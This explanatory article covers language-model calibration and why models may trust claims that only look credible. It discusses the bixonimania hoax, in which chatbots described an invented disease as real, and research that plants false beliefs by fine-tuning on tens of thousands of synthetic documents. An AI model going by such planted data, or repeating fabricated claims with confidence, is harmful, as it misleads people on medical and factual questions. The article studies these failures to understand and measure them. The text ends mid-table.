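# Calibration in language models: telling true claims from claims that only look true

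## The problem: a claim's appearance and its truth are different things

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are language models that have had further training. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. Calibration is hard to learn from text, partly because true claims tend to appear in formal prose, with citations, exact figures and the names of universities or hospitals. These are credibility cues, features of a text's form or stated origin that readers take as signs of truth. False claims can have the same cues, and a model that relies on the cues will be too confident in those claims.

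### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania. Its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. She had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted a case she could trace through the whole system, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She and her team published two blog posts, then two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research not yet peer reviewed. She gave the papers a fake university and a fake lead author, which she expected to count in their favour.

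The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April 2024 under the names of Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, none of whom exist. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May, presented as a randomised controlled trial. Both look like ordinary minor medical papers, with numbered references and statements about ethical approval. The first reports that a program detects the disease with 92% accuracy and that the disease affects 1 in 90,000 people. The second reports a 15% rise in eyelid pigmentation, with p < 0.001.

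Both papers contain obvious warnings that they are fake. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* calls the 92% "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The trial in *Bixonimania* recruited "Fifty made-up individuals". Both papers list the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and the first also includes thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise. Other signs take a little knowledge to spot. The trial reports on people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers place blue light between 500 and 700 nanometres, a range that actually runs from green to red. The plain admissions are all in the body of the papers, so a person or program that read only the abstracts would have seen no clearer sign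 than the odd wavelengths and skin types.

Chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, relaying a report in Nature, quotes replies from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania. Some of these replies came after a direct question about the disease, others after a question about eyelid colour and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

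People made the same mistake. On 27 November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published a real study of dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients at a hospital in Haryana, India, which found that patients with more screen time had darker circles. Discussing that result, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cited the second preprint. Anyone who read as far as that preprint's study design would have seen that its fifty individuals were made up. The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and a resulting loss of confidence in the work. It also records that the three dermatologists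 disagree with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it, and replaced it with a page headed *Withdrawn* that cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". Smithsonian magazine reports that the server has also taken down the first preprint.

### What the case can support

The case shows that a false claim can get from a few web pages into the answers of widely used chatbots, and that a medical journal can mention an invented disease, even though the papers themselves said it was fabricated. It doesn't show that the chatbots accepted the claim because it looked scholarly, since the experiment had no control condition, meaning a second version of the same material that differed only in its appearance. To test whether appearance mattered, Osmanovic Thunström would have had to publish a comparable invented disease in, say, forum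 posts alone, and compare how often chatbots repeated each. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues did test 20 models on both hospital discharge notes and social media myths.

Without such a comparison, other explanations remain possible. A fairly strong one is that a chatbot may repeat the only available account of a term, whatever that account looks like. The word "bixonimania" did not exist before the experiment, so a search for it could find only the team's own pages. The dates are consistent with this explanation. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, and its reference list includes a Medium post with an access date of 30 March. Any chatbot reply from before 26 April must have come from the blog posts, which lacked the formal features of a scientific paper. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American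 that the models had picked up the blogs as well as the preprints, and that she had expected neither.

The same dates make it doubtful that training had much to do with the early replies, because preparing a new model usually takes months. A chatbot with web search can fetch a page when asked a question and answer from it, with no change to the model. Training and search call for different remedies, and the published replies do not show which was responsible. A handful of quoted answers is too few to show whether a chatbot endorsed the disease nine times in ten or once in fifty. Osmanovic Thunström also thinks that the citation in Cureus made the models more likely to present the disease as real. This is plausible, since a peer-reviewed article is a stronger cue than a preprint, but she offers no measurements from before and after the citation.

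### Training without a label for truth

A reader of the first preprint can notice the admission and throw the paper away. What a model's training rewards helps explain why it might fail to do the equivalent. Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next in the document slightly more probable. The penalty at each step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. After a very large number of these steps, the developers have a base model, which has been trained only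 to predict the next token.

The training penalty does not depend on whether a statement is true. Suppose a training document contains the false sentence "Bixonimania is a condition caused by blue light." Training penalizes the model for giving "light" too low a probability, using the same formula as for a correct sentence about sunburn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that no statement in the training text comes with a "true" or "false" label, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. The model can still learn many facts, because documents repeat them. But the next word often differs between a journal article and a forum post, so to predict well, a model must track style as well as content.

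The research paper behind OpenAI's post, which has the same title, argues that a model would still make errors even if its training text contained none. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns. But a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen the date once or never can do no better than guess a plausible one. If the guess is wrong, the sentence is still as grammatical as a true one and seems just as precise.

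The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers now use example answers, ratings from people or other models, and rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. These methods include judgments of right and wrong, so a finished chatbot has had some training towards truth, but its value depends on how good those judgments are. OpenAI concedes that the later stages do not fully remove false statements. It blames tests that count only correct answers, because a guess can gain a point and "I don't know" never can. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined to answer the rest. Counting only correct answers would rank o4-mini first. Ratings from people have a further problem, because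 people also judge claims by appearance.

### Readers respond to appearance too

Psychologists measured how a statement's appearance affects whether people believe it long before there were chatbots. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether they were true. According to a database summary of the paper, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones, in colours that were easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often than chance, even though colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true. The effect is small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, compared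 with about 0.49 for repeating a statement.

Colour contrast is a long way from the look of science. Closer to bixonimania is an experiment by Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, who asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. Both came from real and well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on job applicants with criminal records. To one of the two, chosen at random, he added a sentence announcing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation meant nothing in its new place. It raised the rating by 4.7 points on average, with large differences between fields:

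| Field of degree | Participants | Gain from the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The obvious explanation is that people who can check an equation don't have to rely on the impression it makes. Eriksson notes that he did not test this, and that the groups may differ in something other than mathematical training. People who had read more than 100 research reports showed the effect at least as strongly as those who had read between 10 and 100, so familiarity with such reports did not protect them.

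Weisberg and colleagues had found something similar with brain science in 2008. They gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by an explanation. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* explains that good explanations supplied a mechanism, bad ones restated the finding in other words, and each came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of later work, the irrelevant neuroscience made novices more satisfied with the bad explanations but had no effect on the good ones. Students in an introductory neuroscience course reacted as the novices did. Eriksson notes that experts were no more satisfied with explanations that included the neuroscience, and sometimes less. This pattern is worse than if scientific language had made all explanations equally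 more satisfying, because it narrowed the gap between good explanations and bad.

Readers can have a sensible reason to trust claims that are easy to read. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports three experiments on the idea that people rely on ease of reading because they have learned that easy statements tend to be true. In one, participants first went through a learning phase in which statements that were easy to read tended to be false, and their judgments reversed. On this account, people learn that a credibility cue correlates with truth, and whether they should use it depends on whether the correlation holds.

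### How much a cue should count

The weight that a cue deserves can be worked out exactly if the numbers are known. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 claims, half of them in formal style and half in informal style:

| Style | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 400 | 100 | 500 | 80% |
| Informal | 200 | 300 | 500 | 40% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |

Before seeing its style, a reader should give a randomly drawn claim a 60% chance of being true. The style's likelihood ratio determines how much that probability should change. This ratio is the share of true claims written in that style divided by the share of false claims written in it. Formal style appears in 400 of the 600 true claims (66.7%) and 100 of the 400 false claims (25%), so its likelihood ratio is 0.667 / 0.25 = 2.67.

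To apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, we multiply the odds by this ratio. A probability of 60% is odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 2.67 gives odds of 4, or four true claims for each false one, which is a probability of 80%. For informal style the ratio is 0.333 / 0.75 = 0.44, and the probability falls to 40%. Both results agree with the table. Style is therefore evidence about whether a claim is true, and a reader or model that knows nothing else about the claims is right to trust the formal ones more.

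Letting style decide is a mistake when better information is available. Suppose a reader can check the content, and 95% of true claims pass the check but only 5% of false ones do. Failing it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. Suppose also that style makes no difference to the chance of passing among true claims or among false ones, so that the likelihood ratios for style and for the check multiply. A formal claim that fails the check drops from 80% to 17%, and an informal claim that passes it rises from 40% to 93%. Style still carries some weight, but only because the check is fallible. Genuine papers almost never contain the sentence "this entire paper is made up", so finding it is close to a perfect check, and no number of p-values and references can outweigh it.

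A cue can also become less reliable without anyone having checked the claims. The likelihood ratio of 2.67 is specific to this corpus. Formal prose used to take some effort and training, which is presumably part of why it was associated with truth, but a chatbot can now write it for anyone, about any claim. Suppose somebody adds 300 false claims in formal style to the 1,000. There are now 400 true formal claims and 400 false ones, so a formal claim is 50% likely to be true. The likelihood ratio of formal style has fallen from 2.67 to 1.17, and a reader who still gives every formal claim an 80% chance of being true is 30 percentage points too confident.

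## Why next-token training can teach style as a sign of truth

Pretraining data has no labels showing which claims are true, so a model can't use them to learn how much weight formal style deserves. But a large corpus usually contains several documents on the same subject, and some kinds of document agree with the rest more often than others. According to the consistency explanation, a model learns which features of style go with agreement because this lowers its prediction error, and then gives more weight to new claims that have those features. The model therefore learns to track agreement with the majority, which matches truth only to the extent that the majority is right.

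### From agreement to style

Suppose ten documents in a corpus state a politician's birthplace. Eight give Toronto and two give Paris. A model that uses only the politician's name predicts best, on average, by giving Toronto a probability of 80% and Paris 20%. Now suppose both documents that give Paris are novels, and that novels often disagree with other documents about other people too. The model can then predict the next word better by lowering its probability for the usual answer whenever the text reads like a novel.

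The invented corpus of 1,000 claims, half formal and half informal, can show how much a model gains by using style. Here, "true" in the table is replaced by "agrees with most other documents", and each claim is assumed to have just one rival version. A model that ignores style gives the majority version a probability of 60%, its overall share, in both formal and informal text, and has an average penalty of 0.673. A model that uses style gives the majority version 80% in formal text and 40% in informal text. Its average penalty is 0.500 on the formal claims and 0.673 on the informal ones, or 0.587 overall, which is 13% lower. Training therefore tends to produce a model that uses style.

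The arithmetic would be the same if the majority were wrong. If most documents repeated an old medical error, and journals repeated it most faithfully, a model would learn to associate journal style with the error. Agreement between documents also doesn't help a model identify the truth when no document disagrees. For example, the early web pages about bixonimania all came from one team and agreed with one another.

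So far, style only helps the model predict the rest of a document whose style it can see, which isn't yet misplaced trust. Users mostly ask questions in neutral wording. Trust is misplaced if the model is more likely to answer such a question with a claim from a formal document than with a rival claim from an informal one. Next-token training does not directly reward this preference, because learning a claim that appears in only one document doesn't help the model predict any other document. Whether a preference for a style carries over to new claims therefore has to be tested by experiment.

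The same pressure can also produce something nearer to a sense of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a toy one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model could therefore predict a statement better if it could tell whether the previous one was true. It memorized individual facts within a few steps, and with longer training it learned to separate true statements from false ones internally. A model can use the content of a neighbouring claim in this way only if it already knows something about the subject, whereas it can use style without that knowledge.

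### When a newspaper and a novel disagree

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, ran the founding experiment on style and conflicting claims. They invented 1,000 people, so that no model could already know about them, and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a field of study and an employer. They then made up a second version of each person's five facts that contradicted the first. One version appeared only in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other only in a different style, such as a novel's, where a life might begin "Once upon a time". They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help write 50 templates for each style, and put each version into five randomly chosen templates in its style, so both versions appeared equally often.

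The team then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers). Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, here with the ordinary next-token penalty and five passes through the documents. To see which version the model had taken up, they wrote pairs of short, plain test sentences, identical except that one contained the fact from style A and the other the conflicting fact from style B. The pairwise preference score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the first sentence the higher probability:

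Pr(A, B) = (1/N) × Σ 1[p(s_A) > p(s_B)]

Here N is the number of pairs, p(s_A) and p(s_B) are the probabilities of the two sentences, and 1[...] is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 50% means no preference. The score measures how often the newspaper's version is more probable, not how much more probable it is, so 64% does not mean the model gives that version a probability of 64%.

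| Style A against style B | Score for A, plain test sentences (%) | Score for A, novel-style test sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7 | 63.1 |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Social media against novel | 50.2 | 49.3 |
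| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5 | not tested |

The two formal styles score about the same, as do the two informal ones, and both formal styles score higher than both informal ones. The right-hand column tests whether this is only because the model does best with facts whose original style resembles the test sentence. If so, facts originally written in the style of a novel should have scored higher when the test sentences were also in that style, but they did not.

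These preferences are modest and vary across the five facts. The model preferred the newspaper's version to the novel's 80.1% of the time for birth dates and 55.0% for employers. With novel-style test sentences, the figure for birth dates fell to 57.0%, while the figure for fields of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The score for a single fact evidently depends a good deal on the wording of the test sentence, so the averages are safer to rely on.

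Li and colleagues found a preference in the same direction in three other models of about seven billion parameters, including two Chinese models that they tested in Chinese. Newspaper style beat social media by 77.3% in Pythia-6.9B, 60.1% in Baichuan-7B and 57.2% in deepseek-llm-7B. Within the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size. All these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are little guide to how strong the preference is in current chatbots. The growth with size is some reason to doubt that the preference has disappeared, but a trend within one family of small models is weak evidence about larger models.

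### Making and reversing a preference

The scores show a preference, but not where it came from. To test the consistency explanation, Li and colleagues gave the model features it had not seen before. In one experiment, each biography began with "According to" and a made-up newspaper name from one of two lists. In another, every biography cited the same made-up newspaper, Global News, with a volume number below 1,000 for one version of the facts and above 1,000 for the other.

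They then controlled how often each feature agreed with other documents. For one group of people, the training data contained a biography with feature A, a conflicting biography with feature B, and some neutral biographies that each agreed with one of the two. For a second group, it contained only the two conflicting biographies, and they measured the model's preference on this group alone. When the supporting documents for the first group were evenly split, the score for the second group stayed near 50%. When most of them agreed with A, the model came to prefer A's version for the second group too. This happened even with volume numbers, where no fixed word marks the better source and the model has to learn to compare the number with 1,000. The preference grew during training and levelled off at around the tenth pass.

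For people in the second group, both versions were equally frequent and equally well supported. But the model had already learned from other people which label went with the majority, and this affected what it learned about the second group.

The team next applied the method to the style preference the model already had. Without supporting documents, LLaMA-2 favoured newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when supporting documents were split evenly between the two styles, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels. The reversal is the better evidence, because any additional training might weaken an existing preference, but reversing it would take something more specific.

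The experiment shows that consistency can create and reverse a preference during fine-tuning, but not that it created the newspaper preference during pretraining. Showing that would require pretraining models on corpora that differ in how often each style agrees with the rest of the corpus, which Li and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do. They also warn that results from synthetic biographies may not carry over to real documents, which differ in many ways at once. Post-training can also influence the preference, for instance when raters reward confident answers.

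### Learning which source to rely on

A year earlier, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had found a similar effect with meaningless labels. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, they replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages. In the first stage, the model saw questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions, such as one linking the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. The reliable string always came before definitions that fit the answers (if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, xyz had been a queen), and the unreliable string always came before definitions that didn't.

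In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, all correct, under the same two strings. Afterwards, it answered more questions correctly about the aliases that had come with the reliable string. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

One variation closely resembles the problem of false claims that look true. In it, definitions with the reliable string were sometimes wrong, and those with the unreliable string were sometimes right. When the strings were uninformative, the model relied on whether a definition fit the question-and-answer pairs in the training data. When the strings were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable string more than right ones with the unreliable string, even though the question-and-answer pairs contradicted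 those wrong definitions.

It is unclear why this happens, since nothing in the second stage rewards the model for treating the two strings differently. The team's leading explanation involves gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's parameters. After the first stage, the gradient from a definition was more closely aligned with the gradient from questions about the same alias when the definition used the reliable string than when it used the other one. Learning a definition under the reliable string therefore also shifted the model's answers to those questions. Training with larger batches weakened the effect, as this explanation predicts, but it also lowered performance in general, so the test was inconclusive.

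One result does not fit this account. When the model had to name the person behind an alias, it did better on definitions marked with a new string than on those marked with the reliable one. The team had no explanation. Perhaps the model had learned more about which source to discount than about which to believe, but the effect did not appear when the two training stages were merged into one.

### Labelling sources during pretraining

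In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of each document's source, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%.

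The gain was just as large when the team replaced every address with a meaningless string, so it did not depend on prior information about Wikipedia's reputation. The model needed only a signal of which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may learn during training which groups are useful and then learn more from them, which would be the consistency explanation applied to pretraining. Or the grouping may simply help the model organize what it learns, regardless of quality.

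The evidence doesn't decide between these. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses again sped up pretraining. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while scores for the educational quality of each document made no noticeable difference. If models lacked information about which documents deserve more weight, we would expect a quality score to help. A model may already be able to judge quality from the prose, or the addresses may convey something other than quality.

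Labels can also harm performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial text from formal grammars and found that they improved performance when the prompt was long but harmed it when the prompt was short. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source of a text from a few words. This suggests that these models learn to identify the source partly from the label instead of from style.

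An address can also affect how well a model answers. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses in front of common-sense test questions and gave the model no worked examples. It scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model was the same each time, so the address must have changed how it used what it had learned. But the trivia site's address may have improved the score by signalling a quiz format as much as by signalling reliability, since such a site is full of short questions with correct answers. Unlike the fine-tuning with made-up newspaper names, none of these pretraining experiments included conflicting claims, so they do not show whether a web address affects which claim a model treats as true.

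### Training on false documents

If style mainly determined what a model learns, false documents should teach their claims much better when they look credible. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* on a larger and newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had another model write about 40,000 documents that took the claim for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

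To measure the effect of credibility, the team edited the whole collection in three ways. One version replaced all the invented people and institutions with real, well-known ones, another replaced them with believable fictions, and a third removed names and affiliations. The model learned the false claims equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but this edit changed far more of the text and often made it generic. The largest drop came on a test that used highly technical language. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

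The two experiments tested different situations, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Li and colleagues. In the biographies, the two competing versions had equal support, so style could determine the outcome. In the fine-tuning on false documents, thousands of texts all made the same claim, and the only opposing evidence was what the model had learned in pretraining. A credibility cue may matter mainly when the rest of the evidence is close to even. The fine-tuning result also fits the consistency explanation, since agreement among the documents was what mattered. It fits less well with the idea that prestigious names have a large effect of their own on training.

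The model's existing knowledge partly limited the effect of the documents. The less probable a false claim was to the original model, the less reliably the documents implanted it. After training on a false law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when asked to criticize a text that stated the law.

Slocum and colleagues told the fine-tuned model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. For most kinds of claim, this warning only slightly lowered the model's belief in the false claim. Giving a second model more time to reason also made little difference. The same warning reduced belief substantially when the false claim had come from the model's instructions instead of from training.

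Those warnings came after training. There is little evidence on documents that carry their own warning, as the bixonimania papers did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the definitions of aliases used "is" and "is not" instead of random strings. The model learned the "is" statements better when the test asked directly who an alias stood for, but not when it asked about the person, such as which country they had lived in. The model may have ignored the "not", or it may have learned too little from either kind of statement for a difference to show.

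Next-token training may teach a model a false claim even when the text says the claim is false. In the sentence "It is false that bixonimania comes from blue light", the words after "bixonimania" are the same as in the false claim, and the model gets the same reward for predicting them. The denial has an effect only if the model learns to make its prediction depend on the words "It is false that".

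### Ease of learning

Models might prefer newspapers simply because they learn facts more easily from some kinds of text, regardless of which other texts agree. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles, and ended with higher accuracy, even when no documents contradicted each other. They read this as further evidence of a preference, but we would also expect this result if formal prose were just easier to learn from. The results with made-up newspaper names are evidence against ease of learning being the whole explanation, because the two lists contained the same kind of names and differed only in their supporting documents. Ease of learning may still contribute to the original preference for newspapers over novels.

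A related idea is that truth is easier to learn because one rule can produce all the right answers to a kind of problem, while mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format, so neither style nor frequency could help the models tell which was correct. The errors were random in some corpora and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in others.

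The choice of measure turned out to matter a great deal. Suppose the errors on a problem can take ten forms. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text will give the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer about 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison with a single wrong answer, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore compared the probability of the correct answer with that of all possible wrong answers together, a measure on which copying frequencies scores exactly 50%. (The biographies of Li and colleagues escape this objection, since each person had only one rival version.)

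On this measure, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% against random errors, while the ordinary pairwise comparison would have shown 87.4%. Smaller models showed no preference on the same corpus. Against a consistent false rule, the correct answer got 48.8%, which is about chance once the lengths of the answers match. Krestnikov found one exception, which he cannot explain. When the false rule affected only the first multiplication, the correct answer got 55.6%. He also withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper, including that models favour truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated.

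So training can favour correct answers even without cues from style, but only slightly, and mainly when the errors have no pattern. This preference almost disappears when the errors form a consistent system. If such a system also has formal prose and citations, as a mistaken school of medicine might, neither ease of learning nor style would help the model recognise it as false.

### Frequency

Repetition is a much stronger influence than any of these. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in pretraining onwards, how often a fact occurred in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. Krestnikov found that models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility at question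 time. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 newer models favoured government and newspaper sources named in the prompt until a less credible source's claim was repeated.

Frequency explains why the model favors one answer about a particular person, but it cannot explain the style preference, because Li and colleagues kept frequency equal between the two versions. The consistency explanation covers how a feature that went with the more frequent answers about some people then affects what the model learns about others.

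### Imitated authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) argues that to predict text well, a model must infer what kind of author wrote it. Authors who tend to be truthful may share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The model can then group them into a persona, a type of author, and produce truthful text when the context suggests that type.

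One experiment tested this idea with an artificial arithmetic in which every operation had a true and a false meaning. A small model was trained on equations from labelled authors, who used one meaning or the other. In one corpus, some authors were truthful about nearly everything and others about nearly nothing. When given a new author who was truthful about three operations, the model predicted true answers from that author on a fourth. In the other corpus, each author was truthful about a different set of operations. Trained on this corpus, the model predicted false answers for the same kind of new author. Both corpora contained true equations for every operation, but only the first had a group of generally truthful authors that the model could match the new author to.

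The evidence from a real model is more mixed. The team fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant based on Meta's first LLaMA, on truthful answers to some questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same test, human judges rated 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7%. The model could not have learned these answers from the training questions, so the gain is consistent with fine-tuning having switched it to a truthful persona. But the team acknowledges that a habit of answering "no" would also raise the score, because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on untruthful answers had a clearer effect there, lowering the share to 30.7%.

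This explanation is largely compatible with the consistency explanation, but it describes what the model learns differently. Both depend on features that truthful or agreeing documents share, and formality is one of the features that Joshi and colleagues propose. The two explanations differ in what they predict about false answers. If a model imitates types of author, it may encode the right answer and still give the wrong one because the question reads as if it were written by someone who would get it wrong. In the arithmetic experiment, the team could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating. They did not identify which features mark the truthful type of author in a real model, and they note that these features may have no real connection with truth.

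## What calibration means for a model that generates text

A learned preference for formal text does harm when it makes a model overconfident in a claim. To measure that harm, a tester has to decide what counts as the model's confidence and what that confidence should match. Both are easy to settle for a weather forecaster but not for a program that writes sentences, and two definitions now in use compare the model with different things.

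### A forecaster who answers yes or no

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, trace the idea of calibration to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 gave the example of a weather forecaster. On the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. A model that judges claims can meet the same standard. Suppose it has given a confidence to each of 1,000 claims, and a tester who knows the right answers sorts the claims into five groups by confidence:

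| Average confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 2 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 5 |
| 70% | 250 | 150 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 15 |

A reliability diagram plots each group of claims as a point, with the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its claims that are true on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Here the most confident group is 15 percentage points below the diagonal, which means the model is overconfident, and the least confident group is 2 percentage points above it.

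Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in b − average confidence in b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b and N is the total. For the table, this gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 8.2 percentage points, usually written 0.082.

The measured calibration error depends on how the tester groups the claims. If half the claims in a group have 60% confidence and are true 80% of the time, and the other half have 80% confidence and are true 60% of the time, the group shows no gap. Small groups can show a gap even when the model is perfectly calibrated. On 100 claims at 10% confidence, such a model would typically miss by two or three percentage points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance misses add up across groups instead of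 cancelling.

A forecaster can also have a low calibration error while knowing almost nothing. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who predicts the year's average chance of rain every day is calibrated. A model that assigns probabilities by style alone is also calibrated if the probability it gives each style matches the share of claims in that style that are true. In the invented corpus of formal and informal claims, a model that gave every formal claim 80% and every informal claim 40% would have a calibration error of zero.

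### Many wordings, one answer

A language model can act as a forecaster directly on multiple-choice questions. With four lettered options, the answer is a single token, and the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D are its confidence in each option. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording has its own probability, and longer wordings tend to have lower ones because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. The model's confidence in Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that give that answer.

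Individual token probabilities are no better a guide. The probability of starting with "The" mostly reflects a habit of phrasing. Once the model has written "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" leaves out every answer that began in another way. Calibration at this level also guarantees little. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated token by token, but they mostly produce gibberish.

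### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, get around the problem by repeated sampling. They put the same question to a model 50 times at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the program draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Then they group the answers by meaning. The largest group's share is the semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. They illustrate the method with the answers Paris, Rome and Berlin, to which we can add invented counts:

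| Answer | Wordings in the sample | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris" (14), "It's Paris" (11), "The capital of France is Paris" (10) | 35 | 70% |
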